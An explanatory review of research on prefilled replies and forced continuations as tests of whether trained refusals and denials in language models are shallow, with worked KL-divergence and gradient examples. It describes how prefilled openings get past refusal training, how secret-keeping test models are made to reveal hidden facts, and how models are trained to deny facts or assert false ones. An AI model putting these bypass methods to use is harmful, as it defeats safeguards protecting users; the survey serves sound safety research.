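# Prefilled and forced continuations as tests of shallowly trained assertions in language models

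## How a prefilled reply works and what it is meant to test

Prefilling means writing the first words of a language model's reply and having the model continue from there. Anthropic used to advise customers who wanted structured data from its Claude models to start the reply with a curly brace, so that the model would skip its introductory remarks. Researchers also use prefilling to find out what training has changed in a model. Suppose a developer has trained a model to deny some fact, and the model denies it whenever a user asks. If a researcher writes the start of a different answer and the model goes on to state the fact, then something in the model still produces the old content, though researchers disagree about what that something is.

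### From text prediction to conversation

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence, repeating these steps until the reply is complete. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from all the tokens before it.

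Training on a very large body of text produces a base model, which will continue any kind of document. Given a question, it may write an answer or a forum thread in which nobody answers. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, or on rewards for replies that score well. Fine-tuning makes the model respond like an assistant. It can also instil trained assertions, the subject of this literature, which are claims, denials or refusals that the model now produces when asked.

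Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for software developers, explains that a chat is still one sequence of tokens. A chat template turns the list of messages into that sequence and inserts special markers that show where each user or assistant message begins and ends. The markers differ even between Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, which were fine-tuned from the same base model, and a model performs far worse with the wrong ones. To request a reply, the software places the marker for an assistant turn after the user's last message. Without that marker, the model may continue the user's message instead.

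To prefill a reply, the researcher writes some words after the assistant marker and leaves the message unfinished. The sequence is then the same, token for token, as if the model had produced those words itself. In a standard transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, what the model computes at earlier positions depends only on the tokens, so it contains no record of whether a person or the sampling program put them there. The model treats the opening as its own earlier words because only their place after the assistant marker indicates who wrote them. The words can still look out of character, and Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, found that some recent models detect this.

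Suppose a user asks whether a certain town ever had trams, and the base model begins its answer with "Yes" 70 per cent of the time and "No" 30 per cent. A developer then fine-tunes the model to deny the trams, after which it begins with "No" 95 per cent of the time and "Yes" only 5 per cent. A researcher who only asks the question will now seldom see what the model writes after "Yes". Prefilling the reply with "Yes" lets the researcher see this in every sample.

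### Where the supplied text can go

The prefilled reply is one of several kinds of forced continuation, a test in which a model must continue text that it did not choose. Anyone can run such a test on a model whose weights are public, and Hugging Face's software includes an option for it. Among commercial models, the Claude 4.6 models and their successors return an error when a request ends in a partly written assistant message, although older Claude models still accept one, according to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*.

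Some models write out a passage of reasoning before they answer. Prefilling the start of the answer closes that passage first, with the side effect that the model answers without reasoning beforehand. Closing the passage does not always prevent the reasoning, however. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tried to switch reasoning off in one small model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, by closing the passage at once, but the model wrote its reasoning anyway.

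The researcher can instead supply the start of the reasoning for the model to continue. Wang and colleagues wrote reasoning that leaned towards a chosen answer, cut it off mid-sentence and let the model finish reasoning before it replied. In one example, they asked the model whether it preferred independent or blockbuster video games. The model normally chose independent games, and it returned to that choice even though the inserted reasoning favoured blockbusters. Prefilled reasoning leaves the model room to reconsider, which a prefilled answer mostly does not. Some commercial models do not accept supplied reasoning, so the researchers placed an imitation of a reasoning passage in those models' visible replies. This is a rougher substitute because the model may treat the passage as ordinary reply text.

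With a fabricated earlier turn, the researcher writes a complete assistant message that commits to some position, adds a follow-up from the user and asks for a new reply. Wang and colleagues always used the same follow-up, which asked for one final answer. The model then chooses the opening tokens of its reply itself, which it can't do when the reply is prefilled. If a trained denial lies mainly in those tokens, it may return, so a model could drop the denial after a prefilled reply and repeat it after a fabricated turn without the two results contradicting each other. Claude models still accept assistant messages earlier in a conversation, though Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a new check on its latest models that rejects edits to anything before a recorded reasoning passage.

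The supplied text can also go in the user's turn. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) studied test models, which researchers train to have a known hidden property so that they can score methods for finding it. These models used a fact, such as the user's gender, but denied knowing it. The researchers set up a conversation in which the assistant declined to reveal its secret, then began the user's next message as a guess and let the model complete it. The idea is that fine-tuning may tie secrecy to the assistant persona, the character whose words the model normally produces, so the model may not keep the secret when it writes the user's words. Casademunt and colleagues tried two versions, one with an invented refusal before the user's message and one in which the user starts to contradict an answer the model actually gave.

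Finally, the researcher can drop the chat template and present plain text, which the model continues as a base model would. Casademunt and colleagues did this with models from Chinese developers that had been fine-tuned to give official answers, or none, on politically sensitive subjects. Their text was a transcript in which a censored system answers first and an unbiased one is about to speak. This format removes the chat markers, but it also has the model speak as a different character. Casademunt and colleagues attribute much of the effect to the change of character, so a truthful continuation in this format is weak evidence about what removing the markers does.

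### Leading and neutral openers

Results also depend on how strongly the supplied words suggest an answer. A leading opener states or implies the answer the researcher is testing for, while a neutral opener begins a reply without favouring any answer. In the tram case, "Yes" states the answer outright, so the model can add only details, such as the year the line closed. Those details may be informative if they match what the base model used to write. "Public transport in the town" is a neutral opener, which the model can continue with or without mentioning trams.

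Real openers often fall between leading and neutral, and whether one is leading depends on the question. Cywiński and colleagues used a prefilled reply that announces a secret without naming it. This opener is leading as a test of whether the model has a secret, because it asserts that there is one, but it is close to neutral as a test of what the secret is.

Casademunt and colleagues restated the user's question as the beginning of an answer, which carries the question's assumptions into the reply. For example, one of their questions was how policies in Xinjiang had reportedly affected Uyghur cultural traditions. An opener built from it assumes the policies had an effect, though the model can still describe that effect as benign.

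Wang and colleagues wanted leading text, so they wrote some insertions that argued for the model's usual answer and others that argued against it. To check that the insertions were leading, they showed each one to a second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and discarded those from which it could not predict the intended answer. Researchers who want neutral openers could do the opposite and keep only those from which a reader cannot guess what comes next.

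### Measuring how far training moved a prediction

Reading continuations shows what a model writes. To find where in a reply the training acted, researchers compare the trained model's probabilities with the base model's, and the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. It states how far one probability distribution departs from another. For each possible next token, take the trained model's probability P and the base model's probability Q, and compute P × ln(P/Q). The sum over all tokens is the divergence of P from Q:

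KL(P‖Q) = Σ P × ln(P/Q)

In the tram case, with only two tokens to consider, the trained model gives "No" 0.95 and "Yes" 0.05, and the base model gives them 0.30 and 0.70. The calculation is

0.95 × ln(0.95/0.30) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.70) ≈ 1.095 − 0.132 ≈ 0.96 nats,

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If the models agreed exactly, every ratio would be 1, every logarithm would be 0, and so would the divergence. The order of the two models matters. Measured the other way round, as the departure of the base model from the trained one, the same figures give about 1.50 nats.

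If someone writes "Yes" for both models and they assign the same probabilities to the next token, the divergence there is zero. In this example, fine-tuning has changed how often an answer starts with "Yes" but not what follows it. The divergence over a whole reply is the sum of the divergences at each token, weighted by how often the trained model reaches that point. So if the models also agree after "No" and at every later token, their total divergence is the 0.96 nats at the first token.

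Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, made this comparison along the length of replies and found that safety training had mostly changed the model's predictions for the opening tokens. Researchers call such training shallow. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, define training as shallow when the trained model's predictions closely match the fine-tuning examples near the start of the reply and are almost the same as the base model's beyond some later position. The tram model is an extreme case, in which that later position is just one token into the reply.

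A divergence of zero means that two models make the same predictions after one particular piece of text. It doesn't show whether those predictions are true, and the models might differ widely after a different opening.

### The inference under test

A model has reverted when its continuation matches what it said before fine-tuning and contradicts the trained assertion. Reversion can be observed, but whether it shows that the model never stopped believing the old claim depends on what counts as believing.

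On a dispositional account, to believe something is to be disposed to speak, act and reason as though it were true, across a wide range of situations. A single utterance, whether forced or free, is only a small part of that pattern.

A reversion has several possible explanations. One is suppression, in which the old information still guides the model but training keeps it out of direct answers. Casademunt and colleagues describe the Chinese models this way, partly because those models occasionally give the correct answer without forcing. Another is belief revision, in which the new claim has replaced the old one across the model's answers and reasoning, and the forced opening has elicited a remnant of the old claim that has little effect on either. A third is in-between belief, in which the model has some of a believer's dispositions but lacks others, so neither "believes" nor "does not believe"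 is entirely correct.

The remaining interpretation is that the model merely extends whatever text it has been given, so the result is not evidence of what it held before. Lyu and colleagues use the term "autoregressive consistency" for next-token prediction's tendency to preserve and extend a response already under way. This happens in base models too. Qi and colleagues found that a base model without safety training will usually continue a refusal once it is given the first few words. By the same mechanism, a model given "Yes, the trams ran from" might produce a fluent tram history for a town that never had a tram.

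## Comparing trained and base models token by token

When developers fine-tune a model to refuse harmful requests, its predictions change most at the start of the reply. For other behaviour, where the changes occur depends on the kind of training, and some important changes come late in the reply.

### Ranking the trained model's choices

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) reports an early token-by-token comparison of trained and base models. Lin and colleagues wanted direct evidence on the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues had proposed earlier that year. It holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that the later training that turns it into an assistant mainly teaches it which formats to use with users. Zhou and colleagues had supported it indirectly, by showing that 1,000 examples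 were enough to make a base model follow instructions well.

Lin and colleagues first had the trained model answer a question, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and everything the trained model had written so far, and ranked all possible next tokens by the base model's probability. They called a position unshifted if the trained model's token ranked first, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower. Every position is a small forced continuation, because the base model always predicts the next token of the trained model's text and never writes freely.

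For Llama-2-7B and its chat version, 77.7 per cent of positions across 1,000 examples were unshifted, 14.5 per cent were marginal and the remaining 7.8 per cent were shifted. However, the researchers give a range of 5 to 7 per cent for shifted positions across the three pairs of models they tested. The tokens that shifted often were mostly words that set the tone or structure of a reply, such as "However", "Thank" and "Here", along with words from refusals and safety warnings. In a reply about a dog breed, the name "Chihuahua" and the animal's weight and length were mostly the base model's first choices when it continued from the trained model's polite opening.

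The shift was also largest early in the reply. As the reply went on, the KL divergence between the two models fell, and the base model's probability for the trained model's token rose to nearly 1 by the end. Soon after the fifth token, the trained model's token ranked better than fifth on average in the base model's predictions. Part of the fall in divergence may have little to do with training, because both models have more text to go on late in a reply, and two models given most of the same sentence will often predict the same ending.

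The ranking can also miss changes that matter for a trained assertion. In the tram example, the base model gives "No" a probability of 30 per cent, second to "Yes". When the trained model answers "No", Lin and colleagues' method classes the position as marginal, even though the answer has reversed. The share of shifted tokens is therefore a poor guide to how many claims training has changed.

### Where refusal training acts

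In June 2024, Qi and colleagues measured the KL divergence at each token between the base and safety-trained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. They used another model's compliant answers to 330 harmful requests as the text, whereas Lin and colleagues had used the trained model's own replies. Their method is closer to a prefilling test because it shows what a trained model predicts after words that it would hardly ever produce itself. In both families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on.

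The researchers also ran the converse test, giving base models the opening words of a refusal. Without any prefilling, the Llama base model gave harmful replies to 68.6 per cent of the requests and the Gemma base model to 85.4 per cent. With the most effective refusal opener, these rates fell to 2.1 and 1.0 per cent. The rates for the trained versions, without prefilling, were 0 and 2.1 per cent. The base models had evidently learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so training could make them look safe just by making the opening likely. Trained models, in turn, refuse much less often when someone else supplies an opening that isn't a refusal.

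Even for refusals, the first two or three tokens do not always determine what follows. With the least effective of the five openers that Qi and colleagues tried, the Llama base model still gave harmful replies 16.4 per cent of the time and the Gemma base model 14.1 per cent. Lengthening an opener by a few words reduced the rate considerably, in one case from 14.4 to 2.1 per cent for Llama.

Refusals are an unusually favourable case for this kind of result. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 per cent of its replies to the harmful requests with one of two stock phrases, after which the model has few factual decisions left to make. A model that denies a fact has more of these decisions left. If it says that a town never had trams, it may go on to explain that people there used buses, and the opening words do not supply that explanation. The refusal curves can't show whether training has changed the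 model's predictions for such supporting claims.

### What a change to the last layer can reproduce

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, took a different approach and asked how much of a model's training they could reproduce by changing only the last step of its computation. A language model passes the text through many layers, which produce a list of numbers, h, that represents the text so far. A final matrix, W, turns that list into a score for every possible next token:

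scores = W × h

The researchers left all the base model's earlier layers alone and added a correction, ΔW, to the final matrix:

scores = (W + ΔW) × h

Chen and colleagues adjusted ΔW to minimize the KL divergence from the fully trained model, summed over all tokens. This correction can change how likely each token is given the base model's internal representation of the text, but not how the model computes that representation. They call whatever the correction captures "superficial knowledge".

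For Llama 2, the correction brought the divergence close to zero over roughly the first ten tokens, which is also where the base and trained models had differed most. At later positions it left more of the difference in place. The effect on the model's abilities varied by task:

| Test | Model size | Base model | Base model with corrected last layer | Fully trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies to harmful requests | 7B | 66% | 0% | 0% |
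| | 13B | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| True and informative answers (TruthfulQA) | 7B | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| | 13B | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| School maths problems solved | 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| | 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |

The correction reproduced all of the safety gain but only a little over half of the maths gain. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether answers are factual, it recovered nearly all the improvement in the smaller model and about two thirds in the larger one. In one maths problem, which asked for the total of a bakery bill, the corrected base model set out the steps as neatly as the trained model did, but it added three correct subtotals and got $894 instead of $694. Full training had changed one digit near the end of the answer, from 8 to 6. That change makes the answer correct but would hardly affect an average taken over the whole reply.

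These results complicate the superficial alignment hypothesis, partly because "superficial" can mean several things. A change might be confined to the first few tokens or to the last layer, or it might simply add little information to the model. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, chose the last of these. They define the complexity of a task T at a performance level δ as the length of the shortest program P that reaches that level:

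C(T at δ) = the smallest length(P) for which score(P) ≥ δ

The paper then defines a second quantity, C(T at δ | θ), in which the program may also use a model's weights, θ. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one when a pretrained model is available.

The researchers tested this on maths, translation and instruction following, and found that programs of 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some tasks. But getting the best results from a model that had only been pretrained could take programs of megabytes or even gigabytes. After the later stages of training, far shorter programs reached the same performance. This fits the view that later training makes existing abilities easier to use. It also partly supports critics of the hypothesis, who point out that performance on many tasks keeps improving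 with much more training.

A change that is superficial in this sense need not be shallow. A one-line instruction to deny that a town had trams adds very little information, but it could affect every sentence the model writes about the town's transport. Knowing that fine-tuning adds little to a model is therefore not enough to predict whether a prefilled opening will undo its effects.

### Which words change, and when the model commits to them

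*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026; not the team that studied prefill awareness) compares Qwen2.5-7B with its trained version on harmful requests to find which tokens safety training makes more likely. It averages the change in each token's probability over all positions and requests, then keeps the 50 tokens with the largest increases. The top ten include "I", "cannot", "but", "assistant" and the comma.

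The researchers then altered the probabilities of those 50 tokens while Qwen2.5-7B was generating text. Making the tokens more likely cut the rate of harmful replies from 33.5 to 0.5 per cent, and blocking them raised it to 41.5 per cent. Doing the same with 50 random tokens left the rate at 34 or 35 per cent. Wang and colleagues conclude that safe behaviour relies on a limited set of words. But the larger effect is weaker evidence for this, because pushing almost any model towards "cannot" at every step should make it refuse, whatever its training. Blocking the words is a better test of whether the model depends on them, and it raised the rate by only eight percentage points. Because the method averages over positions, it also doesn't show where in the reply these words matter.

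An ordinary language model writes tokens in order, so the opening might be important because of its place in the text or because the model commits to it first. None of the measurements so far can separate these two explanations, but diffusion language models make it possible to do so. Such a model starts with a row of blanks, predicts all of them together, and fixes a few at each step, so it can fix a word in the middle of the reply before the beginning.

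The same team studied two of these models, LLaDA and Dream, in *Beyond Token Positions* (2026). In the trained versions, the refusal words "sorry" and "can't" most often became the leading candidates within the first 8 per cent of steps and the first 2 to 8 per cent of positions, so refusals came early in both respects. To vary position alone, the researchers put a refusal into the base models' blank replies before generation began, at different distances from the start:

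| Where the refusal stood | Harmful replies, LLaDA base model | Harmful replies, Dream base model |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal inserted | 86.3% | 66.5% |
| At the start | 7.7% | 10.9% |
| One eighth of the way in | 16.6% | 24.6% |
| A quarter of the way in | 35.1% | 35.8% |
| Halfway | 35.5% | 48.6% |
| Three quarters of the way in | 41.9% | 60.4% |

Words that were in place from the outset made the replies safer wherever they appeared, because a diffusion model can use a later phrase when filling in the text before it. They still worked best at the start, and in Dream the effect had nearly gone by the last position. In a further experiment, if a model was already predicting a refusal word at a chosen step, the researchers made it fix that word at once. Doing this in the earliest steps reduced harmful replies from the base models, but after about the eighth step it made little difference.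 Both a word's position and how early the model fixes it seem to matter, at least in these two models.

The study also found that a model can nearly refuse without leaving any sign of it in the finished text. Refusal words appeared among LLaDA's predictions in 98 per cent of the cases that ended in an unsafe answer, but the model fixed them in the text in only 4.1 per cent. In the cases that ended safely, it did so 98 per cent of the time.

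### Decisive tokens later in the reply

The average difference between a trained model and its base can peak at the start of replies even when each reply also contains important changes later. Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, found this pattern in Qwen2.5-32B after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, which rewards a model for answers that a program can check. The team measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence that compares each model with the average of the two and can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. The divergence was near zero at more than 83 per cent of positions with one training method, and at more than 98 per cent with a more restrictive one. On average it was highest at the start, lower in the middle and slightly higher again near the end, but individual replies had peaks scattered throughout.

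The team then tested whether these scattered positions mattered. They had the base model solve problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, but took the next token from the trained model wherever the two diverged strongly. For the model trained with the more restrictive method, about 38 substitutions per reply, or less than 4 per cent of the tokens, raised the base model's accuracy from about 8 per cent to over 25 per cent, matching the trained model. In the reverse test, about 29 tokens from the base model lowered the trained model's accuracy from 25.5 per cent to below 8.3 per cent. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of substitutions grew. The first few had a measurable effect, but most of the gain depended on later ones.

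This matters for prefilling because a prefill replaces only the opening. If a trained assertion depended on scattered tokens in the same way, the model could return to it a sentence later. A researcher who saw no reversion to the old claim would then know that training had affected more than the opening, but not whether the model had given up that claim.

How widely predictions change across a reply also depends on the kind of training. When the Qwen team trained the same base model to imitate example replies, a method called supervised fine-tuning, its predictions changed throughout the reply, though still more near the start. *The Imitation Game* (2026), which applied Lin and colleagues' ranking to reasoning and maths tests, likewise reports much broader changes after supervised fine-tuning than after reinforcement learning.

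Models that write out long reasoning depart further from the early pattern. In *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with models that had not been trained to reason at length. The share of positions where the reasoning model and the comparison model preferred different tokens fell to about 20 per cent early in the reply, then rose to around 30 per cent and stayed there. The disagreements clustered at the beginnings of sentences, on words such as "wait" and "perhaps". Within a sentence, the share fell from about 40 per cent to 15 per cent over the first several tokens.

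The comparison models had only 1.5 billion parameters, so some of the disagreement could come from their size. But when Li and colleagues used a reasoning model of the same size, it stayed close to the large one throughout, which suggests that the reasoning training accounts for much of the gap. In such a model, trained habits can return with each new sentence.

A large divergence can also be trivial. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes trying to find behavioural differences between two models by taking the positions where they disagreed most and sampling 20 short continuations from each. Its examples are differences in formatting, such as which symbols mark off an equation, and the method did not reveal more interesting differences in behaviour.

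### Measurements on factual claims

Most of the data so far concern refusals, style or mathematics. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to factual assertions. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on short answers to questions about places. They then compared its prediction for the first token of an answer with the base model's, using facts that the base model had completed correctly more than 75 per cent of the time. In answers this short, the first token is usually part of the claim itself. They compared the two models only on the fine-tuned model's ten most likely tokens, because the base model gave a lot of probability to words like "the".

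The divergence fell as the number of training examples rose from 60 to 240 and then grew again, especially when the examples were facts the base model had hardly known. After 1,920 examples of these unfamiliar facts, the model correctly answered 83.5 per cent of questions about well-known facts, compared with 93.2 per cent after the same number of familiar examples. Fine-tuning can therefore disturb both how a model answers and what it predicts about facts it used to get right. Ye and colleagues measured only the first token, so their figures do not show whether the model would state the old fact later in a longer reply.

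In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B-IT to make fewer false claims, then measured the KL divergence between the original and trained models on factual claims inside long replies. On the original model's replies, the average divergence per token was 0.0127 for claims that a fact-checking model supported and 0.0166 for unsupported claims. On the trained model's replies, it was 0.0151 and 0.0187. Training changed the predictions slightly more on unsupported claims, though the gap was small compared with the variation between replies. The researchers grouped tokens by whether the claim was supported, not by position. Their starting model had also already been through assistant training, so the figures don't include the effects of that earlier training.

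A model's knowledge can change even when its token predictions shift only slightly, since a new fact may require changing only a handful of tokens. *ADEPT* (2025) applied Lin and colleagues' ranking to models after further pretraining on specialist material, and reports that the models gained new knowledge with little disruption to their token predictions.

This evidence is also limited to fairly small models. Most of the measurements come from models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and the largest have 32 billion. The results may not carry over to leading commercial systems. Applying the method to those systems would require next-token probabilities from both the trained model and its base model, and developers generally do not offer access to the base versions.

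None of these studies makes a token-by-token comparison between a base model and a version fine-tuned to assert a falsehood or describe itself in a particular way. In the tram example, this would mean comparing the two models after a neutral opener, at the tokens where a reply first says whether there were trams, and again wherever a later sentence depends on that answer.

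## Why training settles on the opening, and what happens when it reaches further

Developers usually train a model on complete refusals, yet the effects concentrate in the first few tokens. One explanation is that a base model can already predict the rest of a refusal once given the opening, and training mainly changes predictions that the model gets wrong. If so, the depth of a trained assertion should depend on how poorly the base model predicts the rest of the reply, and training on a detailed falsehood should affect later tokens more than training on a refusal does.

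### Why the rest of a refusal teaches the model little

Lyu and colleagues start from autoregressive consistency, the tendency to extend a reply already under way, and turn it into a precise condition on the base model. The model meets the condition on a set of replies if, for each reply and any small number ε, there is a position t_c after which

P(the reply's next token | the question and the reply so far) > 1 − ε

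The condition means that once the model has the reply up to token t_c, it is nearly certain of every remaining token. This is informative only if t_c comes early, because any finite reply meets the condition if t_c can be its last token. Lyu and colleagues assume that the condition holds for both refusals and harmful replies.

They then ask how much each token contributes to supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example replies. The loss for each token is −log P(token). Training computes the gradient of this loss, which shows how the loss would change if each of the model's weights changed slightly. It then moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. A token with a small gradient therefore has little influence on the weights.

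The derivation has three steps. The first concerns the softmax function, which turns the model's scores for all possible tokens, called logits, into probabilities. Its Jacobian, A, is a table of how much each probability changes when each logit changes slightly. If the size of A is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, then after position t_c

size(A)² ≤ 1 − P(next token)² < 2ε

When one token has nearly all the probability, small changes in the logits barely change any of the probabilities. In the second step, Lyu and colleagues assume a limit, C, on how strongly the logits respond to the weights. The gradient of the probabilities with respect to the weights is then smaller than C√(2ε). Because the loss is a logarithm, its gradient is the gradient of the probability divided by the probability. For each late token this is less than C√(2ε)/(1 − ε), which is close to zero when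 ε is small.

A case with only two possible tokens shows the size of the effect. If the model gives the training token probability p, the gradient of the loss is p − 1 for that token's logit and 1 − p for the other's, so its size is √2(1 − p). If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.05, the gradient there has size 1.34. If it gives a later word a probability of 0.98, the gradient has size 0.028, about 48 times smaller.

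The gradient is small only when the model is confident of the training token. When the model is confident of the other token and gives the training token a probability of only 0.05, the gradient is large because the loss calculation divides by that small probability.

Real models are less certain than the theorem assumes. Lyu and colleagues measured Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful reply. The average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off around 0.5. In the two-token case, p = 0.5 gives a gradient of 0.71, more than half the value at the opening, so the theorem overstates the effect. Lyu and colleagues describe their measurements as evidence for a "soft" version of the theorem, and note that 0.5 is high for ordinary language, which offers many ways to say the same thing. That is reasonable,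 but the loss depends on the exact token, so late tokens could still produce sizeable gradients, even if those mostly teach the model which of several wordings to use.

Lyu and colleagues extend the result from one training step to many by showing that each step leaves the late predictions almost as confident as before, so the next step's late gradients are small too. The proof requires a tight limit on how far the weights can move in total. Suppose ε starts at 0.01 and the late predictions may change by at most 0.1. If early logits were no more sensitive to the weights than late ones, no opening prediction could change by more than about 0.16. In the tram example, raising "No" from 30 to 95 per cent is a change of 0.92 on the same scale. The proof is therefore better evidence about where training begins to act than about a model's state after a full training run.

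### How direct preference optimization differs

Lyu and colleagues reach the same conclusion for direct preference optimization, or DPO, which trains on pairs of replies to the same question. One reply, r, is preferred and the other, h, is rejected. If P₀ is the starting model, the loss for a pair is

−log σ(β × [log(P(r)/P₀(r)) − log(P(h)/P₀(h))])

where β is a constant and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred reply becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with the starting model. Its gradient is the difference between the gradients of the two replies' log-probabilities, multiplied by a single weight for the pair. Each of those gradients is a sum over tokens, so if the late tokens of both replies are predictable, they again contribute little.

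The formula suggests a second reason for shallowness. The weight for the pair shrinks as the gap between the two replies widens, whichever tokens widen it. If the opening words alone are enough to separate a refusal from a harmful reply, the gradient falls for every later token too.

Fewer studies have measured gradients directly. Qi and colleagues did so while training a model to stop refusing, the reverse of the training at issue here, and found that the loss and gradient were both much larger at the first few tokens. They then repeated the training with a penalty for changing the model's predictions, which was strongest for the first five tokens. After training on harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful replies 4.6 per cent of the time with the penalty and 88.9 per cent without it. This is good evidence that its refusals depended heavily on the opening.

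### Continuations that the model rarely tries

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, and training makes those that earn high rewards more likely. Qi and colleagues point out that once a model nearly always opens with a refusal, it almost never begins any other way. Training can hardly penalize continuations that the model almost never produces, so they stay much as they were. Supervised fine-tuning has a similar gap, because people writing example replies don't normally start to comply with a harmful request and then refuse.

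*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) gives a mathematical version of this argument. Let h(t) be the expected penalty for a reply given its first t tokens, averaged over the ways the model might finish it. Young proves that the gradient at position t is a covariance, taken over the possible next tokens. It measures whether the tokens that lead to a higher expected penalty also push the weights in a particular direction. If every possible next token leads to the same expected penalty, the covariance is zero and that position contributes nothing.

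Suppose a developer penalizes any reply stating that the town had trams, and the model always follows "Yes" with a tram history and "No" with a denial. The first token then determines the entire penalty. Young uses the term "harm horizon" for the point by which the penalty is determined. Such training usually also penalizes departures from the base model, which discourages changes to any later prediction.

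Young concludes that standard training can't produce deep alignment, however well developers optimize it. This conclusion depends on the harm horizon being early. If the model sometimes wrote "Yes" and then took it back, later tokens would affect the penalty and training would adjust them, though only as often as the model reached them. The analysis of where training settles also assumes that predictions at different positions can be adjusted separately. In a real model the same weights produce all of them, so training on the first token can also change later predictions.

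The supervised and reinforcement-learning explanations both tie the effect to the point where the model settles on a kind of reply, which is usually the opening but need not be. *ShallowDefend* (2026) provides some evidence for this. Its models write an assessment of the request, then commit to a decision, then reply. The divergence that training produced was spread across the assessment, peaked near the decision and gradually disappeared afterwards.

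### Whether position itself weakens learning

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, argue instead that later tokens get a weaker training signal because of their position, and give two reasons. First, later tokens depend on longer stretches of text, which dilutes their gradients as they pass through the model. Second, early tokens influence all later predictions, so the parameters that affect early positions receive gradients from many parts of the loss, while a later token contributes only to its own prediction.

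The first reason doesn't fit how transformers work. In supervised fine-tuning, each token contributes one equally weighted term to the loss. The gradient from each term passes back through the same number of layers wherever the token is, and attention connects each position directly to all earlier ones, so the chain of steps doesn't grow longer towards the end of a reply.

The second reason is partly correct, since the model's internal representations of early tokens receive gradients from the loss on later tokens. But those gradients adjust the representations to improve later predictions, which should help training affect later parts of the reply. The Llama and Qwen models that Bach and colleagues studied also have no separate weights for early positions. If position alone weakened learning, it would also do so in pretraining, yet base models predict the later tokens of a reply better than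 the first few.

Bach and colleagues define a measure of gradient size at each position, but their main evidence is the KL divergence and a count of "base-favored" tokens, those to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the trained model does. They read these tokens as signs of unfinished training. However, each model's probabilities must add up to one, so training that raises some tokens' probabilities must lower others, and even complete training would leave some base-favored tokens. In harmful contexts the count fell from 45 at early positions to 35 at later ones, but unfinished learning at later positions would suggest a rise. They attribute the high early count to competition between the two models' preferences. The version in the AAAI conference proceedings, *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, also attributes shallow training to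 signal decay.

The proposed remedy, further training that penalizes tokens the base model favours in harmful contexts, is more convincing than the proposed explanation. With this training, the rate of harmful replies after a prefilled harmful opening fell from 96.1 to 16.4 per cent for Qwen3-8B, but only from 85.9 to 44.3 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. These results don't favour the proposed explanation over the others, because they all allow that suitable training could change later predictions.

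The training data may also contribute. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025, a different team from the one that studied refusals) trained reward models, which learn to score replies, on preferred and rejected replies with the ends cut off. On one dataset, a reward model trained on full replies identified the better reply in 75.85 per cent of test cases. Training on only the first 40 per cent of each reply gave 76.35 per cent, and training on the first quarter gave 69.92 per cent. Much of what distinguishes good replies from bad ones in such data therefore comes fairly early. But 40 per cent of a reply is usually far more than a few tokens, so this can't explain the sharpest concentration at the opening.

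### What this predicts for factual assertions

Lyu and colleagues studied only refusals, but their reasoning suggests, by inference, that a bare factual denial should behave much like a refusal. In the tram example, the base model gives "No" a probability of 0.30, which in the two-token case means a gradient of 0.99. After "No", the base model may easily predict the rest of a short sentence saying that the town never had trams. If it gives those words a probability of 0.95 each, their gradients are only 0.07 each. Training would then mostly teach the model to begin with "No".

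Training on a detailed false story should reach deeper than training on the denial, because each detail that contradicts the base model's predictions creates another large gradient. Suppose the training text says that the town's council rejected a tramway in 1898 and built the Mill Street depot for horse buses, but the base model has learned that the depot housed trams. The model might give "horse" a probability of 0.02, which produces a gradient of 1.39 even though the word comes late in the passage. Researchers who teach models false claims through documents use text of this kind.

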